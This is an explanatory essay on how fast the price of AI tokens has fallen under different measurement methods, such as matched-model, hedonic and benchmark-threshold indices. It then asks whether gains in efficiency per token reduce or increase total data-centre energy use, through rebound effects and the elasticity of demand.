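When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a million tokens cost $37.50, averaged over input and output. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on graduate science questions at $0.12 per million tokens. That is a 300-fold fall in 21 months, according to Epoch AI's price data. Yet *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price customers paid for a token stayed roughly constant.

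Published estimates of how fast AI prices have fallen range from 7% a year to 900-fold a year, mostly because they hold different things fixed. The low and high estimates can both be right, because customers used the savings to buy better models.

### Nominal prices, real prices and hours of work

A nominal price is the amount on the price list. A real price corrects it for inflation, so that a dollar buys the same amount of other goods in every year. If the nominal price of AI falls 40% in a year while other prices rise 3%, the real price falls 42%:

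$$1 - \frac{0.60}{1.03} \approx 0.42$$

The estimates in this section are not adjusted for inflation, but adjusting them would make little difference because prices have fallen so steeply. The larger problem is that the product changes from year to year.

The economist William Nordhaus worked on this problem in the 1990s with the history of lighting. Candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs are different objects, but people buy all of them for light. He therefore priced 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a 100-watt incandescent bulb gives off in about 40 minutes:

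| Price of 1,000 lumen-hours | 1800, tallow candles | 1992, compact fluorescent bulb | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal price | 40 cents | 0.12 cents | About 325-fold |
| Real price, in 1992 money | $4.30 | 0.12 cents | About 3,500-fold |
| Hours of work needed to pay for it | 5.4 hours | 0.4 seconds | About 45,000-fold |

The real price of light fell about ten times as far as the nominal price because other prices rose about tenfold. The price in hours of work fell further still, because wages rose faster than prices. According to conventional price indices, which tracked the prices of lamps and fuels, the nominal price of lighting rose three- to fivefold over the same period. Nordhaus concluded that these indices overstated price growth by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

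In 2007 William Nordhaus measured the price of calculations rather than machines, in both money and hours of work. He found that computing performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) cites this work as evidence that computing costs sometimes fell faster than implied by Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

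AI prices can also be converted into working time. Someone earning $30 an hour had to work 75 minutes to buy a million GPT-4 tokens in 2023, and 14 seconds to buy a million Phi 4 tokens at the end of 2024. But a lumen is the same every year, and AI has no such fixed unit of quality. Researchers use benchmark scores instead, in different ways.

### Three methods in an invented market

Suppose a market has two models in year 1 and a third enters in year 2. Prices are per million tokens:

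| Model | Quality score | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| B | 3 | $4.00 | $3.60 |
| C | 3 | Not on sale | $0.90 |

**A matched-model index** compares each model's price only with its own earlier price. A and B both became 10% cheaper, so the index falls 10%. C has no price in year 1, so it does not count until year 3, when it has an earlier price to compare with.

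**A hedonic index** uses a regression, a statistical fit of price to quality, to estimate what a fixed level of quality costs in each year:

$$\log(\text{price}) = a + b \times \text{quality} + d_{\text{year}}$$

Here $b$ is the amount by which the log price rises with each point of quality, and $d_{\text{year}}$ raises or lowers all prices in a given year. The change in $d$ is the change in price at constant quality. The best fit to the five prices in the table has $b = 0.495$, which means that each extra point of quality raises the price by 64%. The change in $d$ then follows from the averages for each year:

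$$d_2 - d_1 = \underbrace{(0.357 - 0.693)}_{\text{change in average log price}} - 0.495 \times \underbrace{(2.333 - 2)}_{\text{change in average quality}} = -0.501$$

Since $e^{-0.501} = 0.61$, the index falls 39%.

A **threshold method** tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score. At a score of 3, that price has fallen 78%, from $4.00 for model B to $0.90 for model C. At a score of 1, it has fallen only 10%, from $1.00 to $0.90.

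Without C, every method would have given 10%. Their results differ because they treat the new model differently. The matched-model index leaves out C's low price, and would reflect C's arrival only if B's owner cut B's price to compete. The threshold method takes $0.90 as the price of quality 3 for everyone, although B still sells at $3.60, perhaps to customers who value something the score doesn't measure. The hedonic index falls between the two because it averages over all the models on sale.

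A fourth measure, the average price paid per token, doesn't hold quality fixed. A customer who moves from A to C still pays $0.90, so the average price doesn't change even though C is a much better model.

Economists often report falls in log points, the change in the natural logarithm of the price, because log changes over several years can simply be added. A fall of $x$ log points is a percentage fall of

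$$1 - e^{-x}$$

A price fall of 0.07 log points is about 7%. Log points and percentages differ more for larger falls, so 0.51 log points is a fall of 40%, not 51%.

### The cheapest route to a benchmark score

In March 2025, Epoch AI applied the threshold method to six benchmarks. For each score that a well-known model had reached, it listed the cheapest later models that matched the score and fitted a line through their prices. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

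The 900-fold annual rate comes from four models over seven months. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 matched it in December at $0.12, a 62-fold fall. The line fitted to the four models fell 53-fold over that period, and extending that rate to a full year gives about 900. The slowest rate is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the coding test HumanEval, where the price fell 27-fold over 18 months. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

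Those prices are per token, so a reasoning model can look cheap even if it writes twenty times as many tokens per question as another model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the cost of whole benchmarks for April 2024 to November 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest market price at the time. They modelled this cost as a function of test score and date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

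The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on competition maths. It fell at a similar rate on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, although that estimate uses only 19 models. The rates dropped by almost half when the estimates included models that earlier ones had beaten. The cost fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA scores, but 1.7-fold in the lowest band.

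The cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending per test.

Gundlach and colleagues also separated the causes of the falling prices. Anyone can host an open model, so they assumed that its price stays close to the cost of the hardware. Prices fell faster for closed models, and they attributed the difference to shrinking profit margins. After removing the effect of cheaper chips from the trend for open models, they found that prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which they credited to better algorithms. The split is rough, because closed models may also have improved at a different pace for technical reasons.

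Epoch AI's newest estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report on the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games such as chess. The cost fell 47% per quarter, which is about 13-fold a year:

$$(1 - 0.47)^4 \approx 0.079 \approx \frac{1}{13}$$

Their main example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached that score at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, about six times the average rate, so the example is not typical.

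The cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it alone offers that level, and that competition then removes the premium.

Their comparisons with other technologies need care, because the ratios are in log points and the periods differ. They say AI prices fell 18 times as fast as lithium battery prices and six times as fast as computing prices. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, or 0.14 log points a year, while AI's 13-fold annual fall is 2.56 log points. In percentages, batteries became 13% cheaper each year, computing about 35% and AI 92%. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973, while the earliest AI figures are extrapolations. It adds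 that the cost on one maths benchmark, FrontierMath, barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

### Price indices for the whole market

A threshold method tracks one model at a time at the cheap end of the market. Statistical agencies need an index that covers everything on sale, and two studies from late 2026 built one.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a quality scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 0.07 log points (7%) a year, and the hedonic index fell 0.51 log points (40%) a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. An earlier version of the paper, which included August 2026, reported a hedonic decline of 0.73 log points (52%). Zhu had taken the August prices from live websites and all the others from archived pages, and this change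 of source caused the sharp drop in August. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median price did not change.

The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from better models arriving at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, as with model C in the invented market. Half of the total fall came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini first appeared in the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

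Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that prices fell 71% a year at constant quality. They used weekly data from the marketplace OpenRouter for February 2024 to October 2026 and gave more weight to models that sold more tokens. Besides quality, their regression controlled for speed, maximum text length, whether a model reasons and whether it is open.

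The matched-model index fell 14% a year when every model counted equally, and rose about 11% when popular models counted more. Two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had started at promotional prices that their owners later raised. List prices changed from one week to the next in only 3.5% of cases. Customers left old models when better ones came out, and a leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose price never changed, held more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025 but lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

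Differences in weighting probably explain more of the gap between Zhu's 40% and Zhang and colleagues' 71% than differences in dates. Zhu also calculated an index starting in February 2024, close to Zhang and colleagues' start date, and it fell more slowly (21% to 23% a year). But for 56 models with known usage in 2025, weighting by tokens raised his estimate of the decline from 86% to 95% a year. That check covers only one year and one marketplace, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the weights explain.

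### The average price paid

Zhang and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token on the same marketplace fell 17% a year. This is 54 percentage points less than the fall at constant quality, because customers moved to better models. Demirer and colleagues found a larger gap in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud up to late 2025. The average price per token hardly moved, while the price of the best performance available in 2023 fell about 1,000-fold.

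Du found the same divide in list prices. The cheapest models' prices halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. But Du's method exaggerates the divide because it defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price drops to $4 leaves the group instead of lowering its average.

The estimates, from the smallest fall to the largest, are:

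| Estimate | Period | Held fixed | Fall per year | As a factor | Log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | 2025 to mid-2026 | The model | 7% | 1.07 | 0.07 |
| Zhang and colleagues, matched-model, equal weights | 2024–2026 | The model | 14% | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price paid | 2024–2026 | Nothing except the token | 17% | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Zhu, hedonic | 2025 to mid-2026 | Quality | 40% | 1.7 | 0.51 |
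| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | 2024–2026 | Quality, speed and other features | 71% | 3.4 | 1.24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Score on a benchmark | 80–90% | 5–10 | 1.6–2.3 |
| Roodman and Bye | Since 2023 | Score on a benchmark | 92% | 13 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's first study | Up to early 2025 | Score on a benchmark | 89–99.9% | 9–900 | 2.2–6.8 |

Zhu also tried the threshold method on his own data. The lowest price per token fell 37% a year among models of above-average quality and 57% a year among models in roughly the top quarter. Both declines are much slower than Epoch AI's 92%. This is probably partly because Epoch AI measured the cost per question and allowed for cheaper reasoning settings, so its figure includes savings from using fewer tokens as well as from lower token prices.

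### The price of a completed task

A fall in the price per token is a poor guide to the price of finished work if models also change how many tokens they use. The cost per correct answer therefore multiplies the price per token by the number of tokens used. Zhu tried to build such an index from each model's list price and the number of output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. One version of the index rose 36% a year, another rose 120% and the third fell 38%, but all three confidence intervals included no change.

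The main weakness of Zhu's study is its token counts. Artificial Analysis measured them only once, in July or August 2026, so two-thirds of his observations pair an older price with a later token count. He withdrew the per-task result reported in the paper's first version and recommends measuring token use every month. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's study, so he cannot use them to test its 13-fold figure.

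The costs per question from Gundlach and colleagues and from Epoch AI are closer to a price per task, and they have fallen steeply. But these estimates cover only exam-style questions and well-defined coding problems with known answers, and they follow the cheapest suitable model, which few customers use for everything. A reader's comment under Roodman and Bye's article argues that open-ended work also needs retries, checks and a person's approval, whose cost would fall much more slowly. For the agent whose run cost $2.50 and whose work took $15 of an engineer's time to review, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI would cut the cost of the run to 19 cents, but the cost of the completed task would fall only 13%, from $17.50 to $15.19.

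### How good are the measures of quality and price?

The hedonic and threshold methods depend on benchmark scores. If a model's training data contained the test questions (contamination), its score overstates its ability, and the price of a given level of ability seems to have fallen faster than it did.

Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on his scale. He looked for benchmarks on which models from different years scored differently even when their overall ability was the same. Six of the nine he could test showed this pattern. It is consistent with contamination, although models from different years also differ in other ways. He then recalculated the index without those six, using three ways of handling the uncertainty in the quality scores:

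| Treatment of uncertainty in the scores | Yearly fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall, without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many plausible scores for each model (the main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Pull uncertain scores towards those of models from the same month | 53% | 30% |
| Treat every score as exact | 59% | 32% |

The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the index changed a lot because a hedonic regression uses the distances between models as well as their order. Two scales can rank models the same way but differ on how much better a new model is, and therefore on how much customers gained when it arrived at the same price. The hedonic index still fell faster than the matched-model index in every combination, so the direction of Zhu's result is more certain than its size.

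Even clean benchmarks don't measure everything customers care about. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark performance but handled less than 30% of the tokens. Customers may have paid more for reliability, familiarity or skill at a particular job. A threshold method that treats a cheap open model as a full substitute for an expensive closed one will therefore overstate the price fall for customers who would not switch.

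Zhu's index also relies on list prices, which leave out discounts for large customers, and it ignores cached tokens and batch service. The prices customers paid fell faster than the index if discounts grew during the period, and more slowly if they shrank. The index assumes three input tokens for every output token. The yearly fall is 36% with one input token and 43% with ten, so this assumption affects the result less than the choice of quality scale does. An index of prices per token also misses tokenizer changes such as the one in Opus 4.7, which made plain text about a third more expensive at the same list price.

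Companies may also sell tokens below cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, the economist Nils Lehr asked how the curve would look with the companies' losses added to the price. A steady subsidy would make every price too low but leave the rate of decline unchanged. Only a growing subsidy would make prices fall faster than costs. If subsidies explained all of a 13-fold yearly decline, companies would be charging less than 1% of cost after two years. Independent hosts of open models could not stay in business at those prices, yet Gundlach and colleagues found steep falls among open models too. Subsidies and launch offers can still distort short periods, especially when an offer ends, as Google's did in December 2026.

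### What falling prices say about energy

None of these series measures energy. Electricity makes up only a few per cent of a token's cost, so the price of a token can change a lot without any change in the energy used to produce it, and vice versa.

In the invented market, suppose that A uses 0.1 joules per token and B uses 0.4 in both years. If C is a small, well-trained model that also uses 0.1 joules, customers who move from B to C use 75% less energy per token for the same quality, though no existing model became more efficient. If C is a large model sold at a promotional price and uses 0.4 joules, the same move saves no energy. The price data and all the indices are identical in both cases.

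A flat matched-model price index also doesn't show whether the energy used per token has changed. A company that moved a model from NVIDIA's H100 to the more efficient B200 could cut its energy per token by about a third without changing its list price.

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress comes closest to measuring energy use, because it tracks how much computation a task needs. They compare their factor of 3 a year with a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency reported by *Intelligence per Watt*. But that gain took two years, so it is about 1.8-fold a year, and it reflects a rise in small models' success rate, not a fall in the joules they used per token. It therefore agrees with the price trend less closely than it appears to.

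A price sets a useful upper limit on energy use only when it is very low. At 8 cents per kWh, the 0.04 cents that Roodman and Bye report for GPT-5.6 Luna buys 5 watt-hours of electricity, but the 30 cents for the answer from January 2025 buys 3,750. The 725-fold fall in price therefore doesn't show how much the energy per question fell.

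## Does total energy use fall when each operation takes less?

A service's total energy use is the energy each unit of work takes, multiplied by the number of units:

$$E = e \times N$$

Suppose $e$ is the energy per token and $N$ is the number of tokens, so total energy use is $E = eN$. If $e$ halves and $N$ stays the same, $E$ halves. But a provider that needs less energy per token can often charge less, and customers may then use more tokens. Total energy use falls only if $N$ grows by a smaller factor than $e$ shrinks.

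### Google's prompts and Google's electricity

Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They credit a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of machines, which together make a factor of 32, nearly all of the fall.

The researchers list mixture-of-experts designs, lower-precision numbers and distillation, which produced small models such as Gemini Flash, but they don't say how much each technique contributed. Google also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, so the large model needs fewer steps. Small models can handle larger batches without slowing replies. To cut idle time, Google moves models between machines as demand changes.

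A 33-fold fall to 0.24 watt-hours implies a surprisingly high starting point of 7.9 watt-hours in May 2024, more than twice de Vries's estimate for ChatGPT the year before. One possible reason is that the median prompt in 2024 went to a lightly used model, and such models use a lot of energy per prompt. Google says that the comparison is between two points in time, that the figure may change with new models and user behaviour, and that no independent party has verified it.

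Google's token processing and electricity use both grew over roughly the same period. At its developer conference in May 2025, the company said it was processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month across its products, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. Its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, according to SDG News' *Google’s 2025 Environmental Report Reveals AI-Driven Climate Impact Amid Soaring Energy Demand* (2025). Their use rose another 38.4% in 2025 to 42 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh), more than double the 2022 figure, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026).

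| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per median Gemini text prompt | May 2024 to May 2025 | 33-fold fall |
| Tokens processed per month, all products | Spring 2024 to spring 2025 | 50-fold rise |
| Electricity used by data centres | 2023 to 2024 | 27% rise |
| Electricity used by data centres | 2024 to 2025 | 38% rise |

The electricity totals are the most reliable of these figures. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 44 TWh of energy use for 2025, including all fuels. In its *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, the accounting firm Ernst & Young found nothing that needed correcting.

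If the 33-fold efficiency gain had applied to every token, the 50-fold growth in tokens would have raised the energy use of Google's AI by about half. This is only an illustration, because the token count covers products and business customers that the median prompt leaves out. Google's total electricity use also includes ordinary web search, YouTube, cloud customers and the training of new models.

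Most of the growth in electricity use at Google's data centres must have come from something other than typical text prompts. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) reports that the data centres used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than the year before. At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, that increase would power 135 billion prompts a day, or about 16 for every person on Earth.

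Google's electricity use rose 38% in 2025, but its computing probably grew much faster. Elsworth and colleagues say its data centres deliver more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, an average gain of 43% a year. If that pace held in 2025, Google's computing roughly doubled.

### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that it cancels. If the rebound is above 100%, total use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

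Estimates of the economy-wide rebound are usually large but below 100%. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector became 5% more energy-efficient. Energy use fell 3.5% in the short run and 2.5% in the long run, so the rebound was 30% at first and 50% later. Another study found a long-run rebound of 87% for Spain.

For AI, the size of the rebound depends on how much the efficiency gain lowers the price of a token. Suppose a data centre installs better cooling, which cuts the energy per token by a small fraction $g$ and changes nothing else. Electricity makes up a share $s$ of the price, so a provider that passes on the whole saving lowers its price by $gs$. The price elasticity of demand, $\eta$, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%. Use therefore rises by $\eta g s$, and total energy use changes by

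$$\frac{\Delta E}{E} \approx -g + \eta g s = -g(1 - \eta s)$$

The rebound, the share of the expected energy saving lost to increased use, is $\eta s$, where $\eta$ is the price elasticity of demand and $s$ is electricity's share of the price. Electricity was about 4% of the price of Qwen3 32B's output tokens at DeepInfra. With an elasticity of 1.2, using 10% less energy per token lowers the price by 0.4%, raises use by 0.5% and cuts total energy use by 9.5%. Total energy use would rise only if the elasticity exceeded 25.

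The result is very different if the gain also saves chip time. Suppose a better model needs 10% less energy and 10% less time on the chip for each token. Chips and the buildings that hold them make up most of the cost, so the price can fall by about the full 10%:

$$\frac{\Delta E}{E} \approx -g + \eta g = -g(1 - \eta)$$

Now the rebound is $\eta$ itself. With the same elasticity of 1.2, use rises 12% and total energy use rises 2%.

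These approximations hold for small gains. For a large gain with constant elasticity, total energy use is multiplied by $(1-g)(1-gs)^{-\eta}$ if only energy is saved, and by $(1-g)^{1-\eta}$ if chip time falls in step. Here is what happens to total energy use when the energy per token halves and electricity is 4% of the price:

| Elasticity of demand | Gain saves only energy | Gain saves energy and chip time |
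|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% fall | 29% fall |
| 1 | 49% fall | No change |
| 1.2 | 49% fall | 15% rise |
| 2 | 48% fall | 100% rise |

Most recent gains in AI belong in the right-hand column. Lower precision, better batching and smaller models all produce more tokens per chip-hour. Elsworth and colleagues found that Google's emissions per prompt from sources other than electricity, mainly hardware manufacturing, fell 36-fold because each prompt needed fewer machine-hours. Chip time therefore fell about as much as energy did.

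### When savings don't reach the price

The calculation assumes that providers pass on the whole gain, but they often keep some of it. Wickham paid 69 cents per million tokens for Kimi K3 and estimated that they cost 25 cents to run. If better software halved the cost and energy per token, and the host cut its price by the 12.5 cents it saved, the price would fall 18%. With an elasticity of 1.2, use would rise 27% and total energy use would fall 36%. If the price had also halved, total energy use would have risen 15%.

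Providers can also cut prices without saving any energy. If competition forces a host to accept a smaller profit and lower its price by 10%, use rises by 5% at an elasticity of 0.5. Energy per token is unchanged, so total energy use also rises by 5%. Gundlach and colleagues attributed part of the fall in closed models' prices to shrinking margins, and that part raises energy use at any elasticity above zero.

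Many users of chat assistants pay nothing for an extra message, so efficiency gains can't reach them through lower prices. A company can still use the saving to allow more messages, give longer answers or move free users to a larger model. These changes all use energy, but estimates of how customers respond to prices don't include them.

Constant elasticity is another simplification, and it matters more for larger gains. If a gain as large as Google's 33-fold fall also saved chip time, total energy use would fall 83% at an elasticity of 0.5, rise 47% at 1.11 and double at 1.2. A modest error in the elasticity can therefore change whether total energy use rises or falls, as well as by how much.

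### When power or chips run out

The calculation so far assumes that providers can serve all the demand at the new price. If a data centre already uses all the power its site can supply, an efficiency gain raises output rather than reducing energy use. When the energy per token halves, a one-megawatt site produces twice as many tokens and still uses 24 megawatt-hours a day, provided its owner has enough chips and customers.

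If the supply of chips limits output, software that makes every chip faster lets them do more work, but they stay busy and use about as much energy as before. A gain that only lowers the chips' power draw can't increase the work they do, so total energy use falls by the full saving, with no rebound.

The large cloud companies say they are in one of these positions. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, as saying in mid-2026 that "we continue to be supply constrained". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the company to lack the capacity to meet all demand in 2026 and probably in 2027. In these quotations, neither executive says whether power, chips or buildings are scarce.

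A power shortage holds energy use constant only at existing sites. Efficiency gains increase the revenue from each megawatt, which gives owners a reason to build more sites. *Position* invokes the Jevons paradox to argue that better hardware alone will not end the power shortage.

### How strongly does demand respond to price?

Demirer and colleagues made one of the few direct estimates of the price elasticity of demand for language models, using 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter of open models that several hosts sell. Better models cost more but also attract more users, which hides the effect of price, and a simple comparison across models gave an elasticity of only 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. The researchers' preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, was 1.11.

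The estimate is close to 1, the value at which a gain that saves chip time leaves total energy use unchanged. Its standard error is 0.22, so the plausible range is about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes both large savings and large increases in energy use.

Demirer and colleagues still conclude that their result is evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run, because most of the response comes from customers switching hosts. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 tokens and one cuts its price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.11, its sales rise to 112. If 10 of the 12 extra tokens come from the other host, total sales rise only from 200 to 202, although the average price fell by about 5%. The elasticity of the whole market would then be about 0.2. Some of the switching is automatic, because OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper hosts.

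The researchers expect the long-run response to be larger. A company may take a year to decide whether to build a product on a language model, so a price change this week has little effect on its use this month. Their method can't measure that slower response.

Google doubled the price of two models on 1 December 2026 without changing them, which would make a cleaner test than most of how price affects demand. But customers can move to rivals, so this test too would show how readily they switch between models, not how much AI they want in total.

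*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) examines whether a cryptocurrency whose mining does useful calculations would reduce energy use, which depends on the elasticity of demand for computing. The paper found no estimate of that elasticity for the matrix multiplication that AI relies on. The closest substitutes were cloud computing estimates of 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013 and about 0.5 in a more recent study. If the price of computing falls in proportion to the energy used per operation, the older estimate implies that efficiency raises total energy use, while the newer one implies that greater demand cancels about half the saving. Both studies cover the rental of general-purpose virtual machines, so neither settles the question for AI.

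### Cheaper tokens and hungrier agents

A standard elasticity estimate measures how much more of the same thing people buy when its price falls. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that cheaper tokens also change what developers build. As prices fall, a developer who once sent the model one short prompt can afford an agent that reasons at length, reads more context and calls tools. They call this effect a "structural Jevons paradox".

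Their model splits the response of token use to price into two parts:

$$\varepsilon_{Q,p} = \varepsilon_{Y,p} + \varepsilon_{\tau,d} \times \varepsilon_{d,p}$$

All the terms are elasticities. $\varepsilon_{Y,p}$ is the change in the number of tasks when the token price changes, and $\varepsilon_{d,p}$ is the change in the complexity $d$ of the software that does them. $\varepsilon_{\tau,d}$ is the change in tokens per task, $\tau$, as complexity grows. The first two are negative, because a higher price means fewer tasks and simpler software. Spending on tokens rises after a price cut if the total is below −1, which requires

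$$|\varepsilon_{d,p}| > \frac{1 + \varepsilon_{Y,p}}{\varepsilon_{\tau,d}}$$

Zhang and Zhang assume that tokens per task grow in a straight line with complexity, $\tau = 1 + \xi d$, where $\xi$ is a constant. That makes $\varepsilon_{\tau,d}$ equal to $\xi d / (1 + \xi d)$, which is close to 0 for simple software and close to 1 for complex software. Take two invented developers whose number of tasks rises 0.6% when the price falls 1%:

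| | Simple chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task, compared with a bare prompt | 1.25 times | 10 times |
| $\varepsilon_{\tau,d}$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Response of complexity needed for spending to rise | More than 2% per 1% fall in price | More than 0.44% |

Spending would rise if the agent's developer made it slightly more elaborate, whereas the chatbot's developer would have to redesign it drastically to have the same effect. In this model, the Jevons paradox becomes more likely as agents make up more of the market.

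The paper doesn't show that developers respond this strongly. Its proposition is that spending rises if complexity responds strongly enough, and its simulation uses the same equations with chosen values. Neither uses observed changes in price and token use. The mechanism is still plausible. Couch's median coding session had about 592,000 tokens, which would have cost $22 at GPT-4's average 2023 price, and few people would have paid that for a routine session.

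The condition is also about spending, which changes in proportion to energy use only if energy per token falls as fast as the price. If new chips halve the price of a token but cut its energy by a third, total energy use rises when the elasticity of demand exceeds about 0.6.

### Growth that cheaper tokens don't explain

Token use also grows for reasons unrelated to efficiency. More people hear about a product, models gain new abilities, and companies build AI into software that people already use. Counting all of the growth as rebound would therefore exaggerate the effect.

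If the price change and the elasticity are known, growth in use can be roughly split between lower prices and other causes. Suppose token use grows fivefold in a year while the quality-adjusted price falls 40%, the yearly rate in Zhu's main index. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lower price multiplies use by 1.3 and other causes multiply it by 3.9. With an elasticity of 1.11, the factors are 1.8 and 2.8. In both cases, most of the growth would have happened without the price drop.

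The growth in Codex users that Johnston and colleagues found for the first half of 2026 is a real example. Zhu's index did not fall over that period, so a general fall in token prices can't have been the main cause. OpenAI had released desktop apps for Codex and opened it to people on its free and cheapest plans. For those people the change was a price cut, but it came from a product decision and didn't necessarily follow any saving in energy.

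The growth spread beyond programmers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among individual customers after August 2025 and 189-fold in organisations. Both groups started from a very small base.

People who use an agent generate far more tokens than people who chat. In the four weeks before 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual users used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of their output tokens. The average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many output tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. In organisations, 17.3% of users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of output tokens. If the share of individual users who use Codex rose from 1% to 10%, and the new users were as active as the existing ones, individual users' total output tokens would grow 2.5-fold with no change in price. The new users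 would probably be less active, since the most enthusiastic users tend to arrive first.

OpenAI's own staff face no limits on how much they use, so their usage helps show whether falling prices are driving growth. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. A fall in the market price can't explain much of that growth, since the tokens were already almost free to the people using them. Better models and new habits are likelier causes. Even a repeat of Google's 33-fold efficiency gain, which took a year, would not have offset the researchers' growth over seven months. However, OpenAI's staff are an extreme case, and the company sells the product that the study describes.

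Demirer and colleagues studied how new models affect total use. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter at the same price, use of the old model fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not especially capable, took little use from its rivals and seemed to add to the total, which fits the idea that low prices bring in new work. But most major releases barely changed the upward trend in total tokens, so something broader than any single launch was driving it.

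Growth in use can also require both lower prices and greater ability. GPT-4 couldn't have done the work of a 2026 coding agent at any price, and a model able to do that work would have had few customers at GPT-4's price. In such cases there is no correct way to divide the growth between the two causes.

### The record of the world's data centres

During the 2010s, efficiency nearly kept pace with demand. Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the computing done by the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose about 6%, to 205 TWh. Energy per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year as companies moved their work from small, half-empty server rooms to large cloud data centres and servers became more efficient.

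*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centre workloads rose 340% between 2015 and 2022, while data centres' energy use, excluding cryptocurrency mining, rose from 200 TWh to between 240 and 340 TWh. The energy use of data networks rose by a similar proportion, from 220 TWh to between 260 and 360 TWh. The ranges are wide because many operators don't publish their electricity use. These figures cover all computing, of which AI was then a small part.

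In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, growth of nearly 15% a year, even after allowing for more efficient equipment. The projection predates the rapid growth of coding agents in 2026.

Electricity use by Google's data centres rose 76% in the two years to 2025, or about a third each year, which is faster than that projection for the whole industry. S&P Global expects Google's data-centre capacity to grow more than 55% by 2030.

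### Does efficiency contain demand or feed it?

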